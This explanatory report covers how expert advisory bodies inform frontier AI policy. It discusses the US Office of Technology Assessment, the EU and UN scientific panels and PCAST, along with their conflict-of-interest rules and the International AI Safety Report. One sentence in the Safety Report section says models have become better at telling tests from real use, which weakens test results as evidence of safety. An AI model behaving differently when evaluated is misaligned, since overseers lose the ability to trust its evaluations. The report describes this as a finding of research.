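# How expert advisory bodies inform policy on frontier AI

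## What is an advisory body, and why do governments want one for frontier AI?

An advisory body is a group that a government or an international organisation asks for advice but that cannot make the decision. Its members may be scientists, executives, campaigners or members of the public. Drug regulators have relied on such groups for decades, and governments now convene them for artificial intelligence too.

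Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" to mean a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Many researchers call them "foundation models". A model that led the field two years ago may be ordinary now, so people who write rules for frontier AI are writing mostly about systems that do not exist yet.

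### The knowledge gap

Officials who want to regulate frontier AI models are at a disadvantage because the developers hold the models, run most of the tests and employ most of the people who could interpret the results. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Montreal AI institute Mila, von Knebel argues that almost all the expertise regulators need is inside the firms they are supposed to oversee.

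Even getting access to a model can be hard. The EU needed months to test Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic, after US export-control orders, according to an AFP report that The New Indian Express carried in October 2026. An EU official conceded that it could happen again.

Officials have to ask for test results. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of these concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer,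 but someone still has to know what to ask and recognise an answer that lacks substance.

Few people are available to do that. Counts of the AI Office's staff in the second half of 2026 range from about 125 to 145, and only a fraction of them work on the most powerful models. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts that number at 36. *EU blir världens AI-polis* ("EU becomes the world's AI police"), from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, gives a similar estimate and puts the likely need at more than 150. It attributes slow recruitment largely to EU pay scales, which cannot compete with AI companies' pay.

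Legislators have the same difficulty. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) describes congressional aides who ask a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, for help when their only instruction is that their boss wants to do something on AI. AI companies fill the gap by sponsoring briefings. Samuel Hammond, who works on AI policy at the think tank, gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many people who understand chips but also makes its money selling them, so it has a financial interest in the rules on chip sales.

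The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad*, an opinion piece from autumn 2026, argues instead that lawmakers already have more advice than they can absorb, most of it from people with something at stake, and lack the capacity to work out which parts are true. The kind of body worth building depends on which problem officials have. A panel that meets a few times and writes a report will help if they merely lack information, but if they lack people who can sort the information, the report gives them more to sort.

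Governments have decent reasons to convene advisory bodies. Von Knebel points out that panels are cheap and quick to set up, bring computer scientists together with lawyers and ethicists, and can give officials early warning. But he worries that once the advisers leave, a regulator that has borrowed expertise without building its own may end up more dependent on outsiders than before. If those outsiders come from the companies being regulated, this can lead to regulatory capture, in which public bodies come to serve the industry rather than the public.

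### Four types of body

Bodies that advise on AI fall into four broad types, which are easiest to tell apart by what a government wants from each.

Members of a scientific panel are chosen for their expertise and serve in a personal capacity. They usually produce a scientific assessment, in which they weigh the published evidence and report what is known, disputed and unknown, without running new experiments. The UN General Assembly created one such panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Members of a stakeholder forum represent interests such as companies, trade unions or civil society, and officials consult them to find out who would object to a rule and why. The AI Act provides for an advisory forum of this kind.

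When a government wants a text more than an opinion, it sometimes appoints a commission that must draft guidelines, a code or material for a bill. The European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI, for example, had such a mandate and wrote ethics guidelines. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024. Assemblies suit questions that expertise can't settle, such as how much risk people will accept for a given benefit.

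Real bodies mix these types. The High-Level Expert Group included both academics and company representatives, so it was partly a stakeholder forum despite its name. Mixing types does less harm than putting a question to the wrong type of body. Chemists can estimate whether a model would give real help to someone trying to make a nerve agent, but they have no special standing to say how much of that risk the public should bear. A citizens' assembly has some standing on that second question but lacks the expertise to make the estimate.

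### What advice contains, and when people use it

Advisers can describe evidence or recommend action. For example, they might report that a safeguard failed in half of the published tests, or they might say that developers should have to publish such tests before release. Recommendations are easier to act on and easier to check up on later, since anyone can see whether a law contains the recommended clause. But recommending a policy means making a choice that nobody elected the adviser to make.

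In 2006, Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made the case for describing policy options to Congress rather than recommending one. He argued that the US National Academies generally bring experts together to agree on what Congress should do, whereas many members do not want to be told what to do. They want a trustworthy account of their options, with the pros and cons of each. His argument appears in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service. Richard Sclove, in a study for the Wilson Center, objected that this sort of analysis gives a misleading impression of objectivity, because any study involves value judgements, such as which effects to examine and which options to list. That seems right, and it is a reason for analysts to explain how they picked the options. But describing options still differs from recommending one,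 because even a slanted list leaves the vote to the legislator.

Neither sort of advice has an effect unless people use it, and the classic account of when they do comes from environmental policy. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. It concluded that information has to be credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. Information is credible if its users find it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it is relevant to a choice they face and reaches them in time. It is legitimate if they regard the process behind it as unbiased, fair and attentive to their values and concerns. The journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, appeared in 2003.

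All three are judgements that an audience makes, so the same report may satisfy a ministry but not a farmers' union. Scientists tend to focus on credibility and neglect the other two. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, whose writers pursued questions that had little interest for the parties to the UN biodiversity convention. The parties largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries began to question a process that included so few of their own scientists. Improving one quality can also damage another. If officials help to set the questions, the answers become more relevant to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science.

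The evidence for this comes from case studies in environment and development policy, where problems move more slowly than in AI. *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on crisis communication, counts more than 30 of these studies. The three qualities make a good checklist, but they are not a reliable way to predict which AI report a minister will read.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

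In the 1960s, members of the US Congress made complaints about technology that would also apply to AI today. Senator Edward Bartlett observed in 1963 that the President could call on the whole scientific community, while congressional committees often had to rely on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Disputes over a supersonic airliner and an anti-ballistic missile system strengthened this complaint. By 1972, Representative Chuck Mosher described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies' experts. That October, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the first standing body to assess new technology for a legislature.

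The office's founders designed it so that neither party would control it. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for a six-year term, decided which studies went ahead and authorised the release of finished reports. Committee chairs requested studies, in practice usually jointly with the committee's senior member from the other party.

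When board members of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) released a report, they vouched only for the process behind it. Peter Blair, an assistant director, gave an example in a 1994 speech preserved in *The OTA Legacy*, the archive that OTA staff assembled as the office closed. One member voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its policy options. Blair thought the man had honoured both of his duties. In the early years, board members had a say in appointing staff, but they gave this up in the late 1970s, when they recognised that objective analysis required it.

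A typical OTA assessment took 18 to 24 months and had direct costs of around $500,000. For each major study the staff, who numbered about 200 by the end, gathered a panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times to criticise the plan and the drafts. The staff did not ask the panel to agree. Blair remarked that Congress probably would not have wanted the study if a consensus had been available. The reports set out options and their consequences, and seldom recommended anything. Over two decades OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and its annual budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995.

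The New Republic describes how this worked in 1980, when Congress was considering a bill to make explosives manufacturers add taggants, chemical markers that might let investigators trace a bomb through the supply chain. The manufacturers told lawmakers that taggants were expensive and ineffective. OTA's analysts found that the markers could help the police but also had problems with safety and cost, and they set out several options without recommending one. Congress sided with the manufacturers, but it could check their claims against OTA's analysis. Three years later, the Reagan administration moved to use polygraphs more widely to hunt for leaks. OTA concluded that the machines could register stress but could not reliably tell deception from other kinds of anxiety, and Congress imposed a temporary moratorium on the plan.

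Those cases come from an article arguing for OTA's revival. OTA's opponents pointed to its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed missile shield. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, generally praised OTA's independence and quality control but accused some of its staff of putting the goal of discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis. OTA's director sent the disputed study to three reviewers, who commended it, but Heritage called them unsympathetic to strategic defence. Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking the office over the affair in 1988. Representative Rush Holt later said that OTA's staff had seen that the technology would not work as claimed and had said so.

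Other critics found the office slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often came well after the decisions they were meant to inform. But the argument that prevailed in 1995 was that the office duplicated the work of other congressional agencies. A new Republican majority wanted to shrink the government, starting with Congress. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of Congress's budget, spoke of OTA's "invaluable service" but maintained that Congress's auditors and its research service could do the same work. Congress cut off the money, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

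Gregory Kunkle, a historian who wrote about OTA that year, thought its supporters had no good way to defend it. If they claimed that it did more than supply information, they would alarm a majority that disliked anything resembling industrial policy. But if they claimed only that it supplied timely information, they could not explain why the research service should not take over its work.

Congress probably did not close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for lack of credibility. A 1993 study by two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, and in a 1990 survey of congressional staff no respondent rated it "not useful". The lasting complaints concerned relevance, because reports arrived late, and legitimacy, because many Republicans believed that the office made liberal policies look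 scientific. It is hard to say how much either complaint mattered compared with the wish to cut spending.

Lawmakers kept using OTA's work after it closed. In November 2001, after someone mailed anthrax to the Senate, members at a hearing cited a 1993 OTA report on weapons of mass destruction. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gradually took over part of OTA's role and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so reviving OTA would take little more than an appropriation, but several attempts to fund it have failed.

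The latest attempt to revive the office is a bill that Representative Mark Takano and four colleagues from both parties introduced on 29 October 2026, citing AI as a prominent reason. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, the bill would keep the bipartisan board for major assessments but let any member request technical help without the board's approval and get an answer within 14 days. This addresses the old complaint about speed, but it also makes the office more like the research service, which Kunkle saw as the danger. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* reports that the bill specifies no funding; the most recent funding request was $6 million.

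## Who is chosen to advise, and how are conflicts of interest handled?

The founders of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) protected its independence by giving each party half the seats on its board. The bodies that now advise on frontier AI have no such board, and their independence depends instead on rules about who may join, who pays them and what they must disclose.

The rules for choosing advisers and handling their conflicts of interest differ widely between the EU, the UN and the US. The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office and can send it formal warnings about models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes a yearly assessment for governments. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) gives the US president advice from outside the federal government.

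### Appointment

The European Commission picks the members of the EU panel. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's rules, requires it to hold a public call for applications first. The Commission also appoints the chair and vice-chair, whom the members recommend by majority vote, and may dismiss an expert who no longer meets the conditions.

Under Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In the United States, the president chooses PCAST's members. President Trump re-established the council through Executive Order 14177, according to the White House's *President's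 Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), and made two of his officials its co-chairs.

An open call attracts more candidates but leaves the appointing authority with plenty of discretion. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to the UN panel in about five weeks, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and roughly one in 65 got a seat. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, put the number of applicants to the EU's panel in the hundreds.

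Calls for applications also take time. The European Commission opened its call in June 2025 and announced the result on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The UN took about five months. Invitation was no quicker in Washington, where 14 months passed between the executive order and the first 13 appointments.

Governments that choose the experts may also want a say in what they write. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a council of 40 states that could amend the panel's annual report by a two-thirds majority, because governments would be more likely to use a report they had approved. The UN did not adopt this, and it promises in its *FAQ* that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. States still control the appointments and the calendar, as Tucker,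 Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026). They treat independence from states as a separate problem from independence from industry.

### Sixty seats and their quotas

The EU regulation allows up to 60 experts on the panel, and the Commission decided to fill all 60 seats. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these 30 countries should have at least one national on the panel and may have no more than three.

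Four-fifths of the 60 seats is 48, so if all 30 countries take one seat each, at least 18 more must go to their nationals, which leaves at most 12 for the rest of the world. The limit of three members per country only stops the largest countries from crowding out the others. It does not make the panel hard to fill, since the 30 countries could supply up to 90 members.

The European Commission's list of members, last updated on 5 November 2026, meets these limits. It contains 49 nationals of the 30 countries, one more than the minimum. Seven countries have the maximum of three members: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Every EU country has at least one. Liechtenstein has none, which the regulation permits if no suitable candidate applied or if the panel needed the seat to cover an area of expertise.

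The other 11 members come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (two each), and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine (one each). The Swiss member is easy to misclassify because the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) referred loosely to "EU or EFTA" countries. Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the EEA, so its member does not count towards the 48.

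Zenner thought the quotas were a mistake. National governments had to approve the regulation, and he said they used that power to press for guaranteed seats. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready to deal with frontier models, and he urged the Commission to use its exceptions. The Commission still gave each country a seat. We can't tell from the members' nationalities whether the panel lost expertise as a result. But the Commission filled 11 of the 12 places open to outsiders, which suggests that it might have appointed more of them if it could.

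The UN allows at most two members of the same nationality and two with the same affiliation, and it bars its own employees. The affiliation limit is the only numerical limit in the resolution on how many seats one AI company could hold, and it does not cap the total held by all AI companies.

### Experts and representatives

EU experts serve renewable two-year terms. UN panel members serve for three years, from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, although the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027. Short terms make it easier to bring in people who know the latest models, but members who hope for renewal have a reason not to annoy whoever grants it.

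Members of both panels serve in a personal capacity. Article 68 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) forbids the EU's experts to seek or take instructions from anyone. Companies and civil society groups sit in a separate advisory forum, where they can argue openly for their interests.

In the United States, one law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, covers both independent experts and representatives of particular interests. It applies to most committees that a president or federal agency sets up to get advice from people outside government, including PCAST. Membership must be fairly balanced in the points of view represented and in the functions the committee has to perform. The government must announce meetings in advance, normally let the public attend, keep minutes and make the committee's papers available. It can close a meeting for certain reasons, such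 as protecting national security or trade secrets. The balance requirement is harder to enforce than the openness rules, because the Act sets no numbers for balance and judges have disagreed over whether courts can rule on it at all.

The ethics rules for a member depend on why they were appointed. Someone appointed for their own expertise usually becomes a special government employee, in effect a part-time official. These members file a financial disclosure, and a criminal statute bars them from working on particular matters that affect their finances unless they have an exemption or a waiver. A "representative" speaks for an outside group, such as chipmakers or a trade union, and is not a government employee, so neither the statute nor the disclosure requirement applies.

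A chip executive advising an agency on a new export rule as a special government employee would have to sell her shares, stay out of the discussion or obtain a waiver. As a representative of the chip industry, she could keep the shares and argue for a looser rule, because everyone would know whom she spoke for. The arrangement is sensible as long as agencies use the labels honestly. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office warned that some agencies were appointing people as representatives when they wanted their independent judgement, and so skipping the ethics checks.

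The conflict-of-interest statute covers particular matters, such as a contract or a rule for one industry, but not broad policy that affects many sectors at once. A presidential council's general advice on how to keep the country ahead in technology would probably fall outside it, even if an adviser's company stood to gain.

### Pay, staff and papers

The EU pays an expert who acts as rapporteur (lead drafter) or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. Members can also prepare a formal warning about a model on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no fee for this work, which is the most likely to cause trouble for a company or for the Office. PCAST's members are volunteers. The UN resolution contains no rule on pay, though it encourages donors to cover travel for participants from developing countries. Unpaid service is easier for salaried professors and wealthy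 executives than for freelance researchers.

The EU panel's staff come from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. They check members for conflicts of interest, and the panel needs their agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. The Commission decides who works on which task after consulting the chair. These arrangements give the Commission a good deal of influence over the panel that advises it. The UN panel gets its staff mainly through the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The UN says these staff do not direct the scientific work, but Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation because the office has its own policy aims.

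Neither panel has strong rules on showing disagreement. The EU regulation's list of what staff must publish includes opinions (unless they contain confidential material) and the conclusions of hearings, but not minutes or minority opinions. The UN panel said in its preliminary report of July 2026 that no member endorsed every point. Tucker and colleagues objected that this obscured the disputes the panel should set out. OTA had avoided the problem by not asking its advisory panels to agree.

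| Body | Who appoints | Size and quotas | Term and pay | Rule on conflicts of interest | What the public can see | Seats held by people employed by AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Commission, after an open call | 60; at least 48 from EU and EEA-EFTA countries; one to three per country | 2 years, renewable; pay for requested tasks | No job or contract with an AI provider; declaration; exclusion or recusal | Declarations, CVs, rules of procedure, most opinions | None allowed |
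| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list after an open call | 40; at most two per nationality or affiliation | 3 years; no rule on pay | Disclosure at nomination and throughout the term | Annual report; no duty to publish declarations | Some members from the private sector; the UN's *FAQ* gives no number |
| US committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act | President or agency | No fixed size; balance of viewpoints | Committee normally ends after 2 years unless renewed; pay varies | Ethics law for special government employees, not for representatives | Most meetings, minutes and papers; members' financial disclosures usually confidential | No limit |
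| PCAST | President | Up to 24 | Unpaid | As for other US committees | As for other US committees | Of the first 13: two at model developers, seven if chip, server and cloud suppliers count |

The PCAST figures depend on what counts as an AI company. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin of Google come from companies that build frontier models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle come from companies that sell chips, servers and computing capacity. The figures cover the members the White House named in March in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026), when more appointments were still to come.

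### Should industry ties disqualify an expert?

In September 2024, before the Commission wrote the panel's detailed rules, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked it to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. ICCL's letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. On this view, an expert can have a conflict without being on a company's payroll. The AI Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts, but ICCL agrees with David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, whom it quotes as saying that conflict of interest "cannot be managed" and "must be eliminated."

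ICCL also argues that if the panel is not objectively impartial, an AI company could go to court and overturn a decision that relied on the panel's advice. The letter cites a case from March 2024 in which a drug company successfully challenged a decision in this way. An appearance of bias may be enough for such a challenge to succeed, even if the expert's advice was sound, and the companies that fund researchers would benefit.

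The usual argument against strict exclusion is that it would leave too few people who understand frontier models. Zenner observes that the best people in the field often have industry ties through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He sees no problem as long as a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who turned down Google funding, was more worried. In *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, an older investigation of the EU's High-Level Expert Group, he called it a huge problem that AI researchers can hardly avoid industry money.

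ICCL's own letter gives some support to the claim of scarcity by quoting Jonathan Kanter, a US antitrust official, who said that truly neutral academic experts were becoming rare in a range of fields. If that is also true of AI, a strict rule would exclude most candidates. ICCL answers that the EU and its member states fund excellent academics of their own, and that experts with conflicts could join the advisory forum instead.

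Zenner's idea of group impartiality is hard to apply when only a few members do the work. Sixty people can balance one another in a vote, but for a requested task the Commission may appoint one rapporteur and two contributors to do the drafting. If two of those three have worked with the same developer, it doesn't help much that 40 colleagues have not. Under the regulation, the Commission must consider conflicts when it assigns tasks, so a lot depends on how carefully officials do this.

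The EU ended up between the two positions. During their term, experts may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one. Under the AI Act, a provider can be any company that puts an AI system on the market, including a professor's small start-up. But past jobs do not disqualify an expert, and neither does money that a company has paid to the expert's university or institute. Panel member Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024, and another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Zenner hoped for experts with this kind of experience, though ICCL's letter gives reason to worry about it.

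The Commission filled all 60 seats despite barring current employees, so such a ban is workable. Nobody tried ICCL's stricter standard, so it is unclear whether that would have worked too. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU's, which is a small hint that suitable experts are scarce.

Morse and colleagues proposed a more finely graded rule for the UN. The core committee of 15 to 20 experts would have excluded current employees of companies and governments, and people with large consulting fees from either, but admitted former employees. Each working group, of similar size, could have included up to three experts with industry ties. A separate industry council would have met the committee at least three times a year. Its members could have commented on the working draft of the annual report and, if they all agreed, added footnotes to it. This would have let company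 staff share what they know without sitting on the committee that wrote the report. The UN instead chose a single group of 40 and relies on disclosure.

The panel's ban does not cover everyone who advises the Commission. In June 2026 four campaign groups demanded that the Commission revoke the appointment of its AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) reported in *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission* that he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens and sits on the boards of an investment fund and a company that supplies power to data centres. He had suspended his advisory roles at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai. Newswav's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* reported that the Commission did not regard the Siemens post as a conflict, and that its spokesperson said he was there for innovation, which goes with regulation.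 Siemens sells AI products, so the scientific panel's rules would probably have barred him from serving on it.

PCAST is much further from ICCL's ideal. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on it were university scientists and two were chief executives, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). The first 13 members of the new council include one university scientist, the physicist John Martinis. Earlier presidents also appointed people from industry, but usually research directors and chief technology officers, who tend to know more about the science than chief executives and have less responsibility for the share price. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that nearly every member had a direct financial stake in the policies at issue, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*. Sacks, the co-chair,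 said the council's purpose was to make sure America wins in AI. Executives who build chips and data centres have a lot of knowledge relevant to that aim, but they are badly placed to judge whether it is the right one.

### What the declarations reveal

The EU asks experts for the most detail about their interests. The form attached to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) covers jobs, consultancies, advisory posts and research funding over the past five years, including support that went to the expert's research institution. Experts must also list patents, positions they have publicly defended, and relevant interests of their spouse, parents and children. They must declare any current investment in a single company with an interest in the field if it is worth more than €10,000 or carries at least 5% of the votes.

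When an expert declares an interest, Commission officials decide whether it amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can refuse the appointment or keep the expert out of particular meetings, drafting work or votes.

The Commission publishes members' declarations, so anyone can look up which organisations each member has worked for or taken money from, and when. But the form has no column for the size of a grant, so €5,000 from a developer can look the same as €5 million. An expert with €9,000 in each of ten AI companies would have nothing to declare under investments. The regulation also does not require the Commission to publish its decisions about conflicts, so a reader could learn that an expert used to work for a developer without finding out whether she took part in a discussion of that developer's models. Such conflicts could already arise. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific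 panel holds second regular meeting* reported that in autumn 2026 the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Members of the UN panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and throughout their term, but the resolution does not require these disclosures to be published. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations by individual members in the preliminary report. The report named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues complained that outsiders cannot check for capture, though they stressed that these omissions were not evidence of it.

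Other scientific bodies offer several models for handling conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN to publish full declarations and set up a similar committee, with rules on when a member must step aside. They are right to ask for both, because disclosure alone does not stop a member with a conflict from continuing to draft.

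They also raise a concern that financial disclosure forms cannot address. The UN report gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, which matched the research interests of some of its best-known members. They do not question anyone's integrity, but people who have spent years studying a risk tend to think it important, whoever funds them. The best remedy is probably for the panel to explain how it chose its topics. The EU form at least includes a question about which opinions experts have defended.

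In the United States, special government employees on advisory committees generally file confidential disclosures, so journalists have had to work out PCAST members' interests from other sources. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) used wealth rankings and stock-market filings. It found that Marc Andreessen's investment firm holds stakes in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI, and that Jacob DeWitte's nuclear company has a deal to power Meta's data centres. The headline claim is weak for Martinis, whose start-up builds quantum computers. The magazine could find no reliable public figure for his wealth or that of two other members.

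## How do international scientific panels agree on what is known about AI?

Readers can use declarations of interest to judge each adviser separately, but a panel's members are jointly responsible for the single text it publishes. They have to agree on which studies to rely on, how to handle conflicting results and how confidently to state their conclusions.

Two international groups now assess what is known about AI. One, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report. The other is the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. People usually compare both groups to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science since 1988.

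### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research and runs no experiments of its own. Its 195 member governments agree on the outline of a report and nominate scientists, and a bureau of elected scientists picks the authors. For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications. Governments had agreed on its outline in September 2017, almost four years before the volume appeared.

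Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rely mainly on peer-reviewed papers that journals have accepted by a cut-off date. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Reviewers submitted more than 78,000 comments on the 2021 volume. Authors must answer each comment in writing, review editors check that they do, and the IPCC eventually publishes the comments and answers.

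When studies disagree, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) grades its findings. It judges how much evidence there is and how well it agrees, and combines the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If it can estimate a probability, it uses words with fixed meanings: "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. *Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis* gave 0.8 to 1.3°C as the likely range of warming that humans had caused by the 2010s, meaning there was at least a 66% chance that the true figure lay in that range. Later evidence can disprove such a claim much more easily than a claim that something "may" happen.

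Finally, government delegates review the summary for policymakers line by line, and all of them must accept every sentence. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole without editing them, so the scientists control the full report but share control of the summary, which is the part most officials read.

Delegates used this power in Berlin in 2014, for example, when they removed figures from the summary on cutting emissions because the figures grouped countries by income, which some governments feared would hurt them in climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the longer report. The IPCC loses some content this way, but it gets a summary that its member governments cannot easily disown.

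In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls this sort of arrangement a fragile equilibrium. Scientists need freedom from political influence for their work to be credible, but governments need assessments that take account of political realities. Neither AI body lets governments approve its text, so both must win governments' trust in other ways.

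### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The governments there agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and the UK asked Bengio to lead it. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The report's secretariat is based in the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests models.

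The report focuses narrowly on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks, leaving others to discuss most of the benefits. Specialists draft the sections, then senior advisers, outside reviewers and an expert advisory panel comment on them. Around 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate the panel's members. About 100 experts take part in all.

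The nominees can object to a sentence but cannot remove it, because Bengio and the writers have the final say. This is the biggest difference from the IPCC. It saves a lot of time, but it also means that no government has committed itself to the text. The United States took part in the first edition but did not back the second, which was still published. Under the IPCC's rules, one determined government could have delayed the summary.

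Companies also comment on the drafts, and reviewers of the 2025 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They can correct mistakes about how their models work that few outsiders would notice, but they also have an interest in how the report describes their products. Bengio's team names the reviewing organisations but doesn't publish their comments, so outsiders can't see what changes a company asked for or whether the team made them. The team could fix this by publishing the comments, as the IPCC does.

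The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi. It sorts risks into deliberate misuse, malfunctions and harms from widespread use. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, but adoption was still below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In the studies that Bengio's team reviewed, people mistook AI-generated text for human writing 77% of the time and AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time. Early clinical evidence suggested that professionals who rely heavily on AI can lose some of their skills.

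On other points, the team said it did not know. AI helps people find flaws in software, but there was too little data to tell whether attackers or defenders had gained more. Some tools could turn a single photograph of a child into sexualised images, but nobody could say how common this was. The team also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a good test result was weaker evidence of safety than before.

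### The UN panel and its first report

An earlier advisory body proposed the UN panel, and the General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. That consensus broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the 40 nominees by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but two scientists from the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on it.

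The panel's mandate covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in everything except military use. The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists its seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in research, medicine, schools and farming
- effects on the economy
- security and the environment
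- human rights, democracy and the information that people rely on
- culture, personal wellbeing and autonomy, and the safety of children
- how organisations and governments manage AI, and how reliable it is

This breadth makes the report relevant to countries that will never train a frontier model. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes a machine translation system that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

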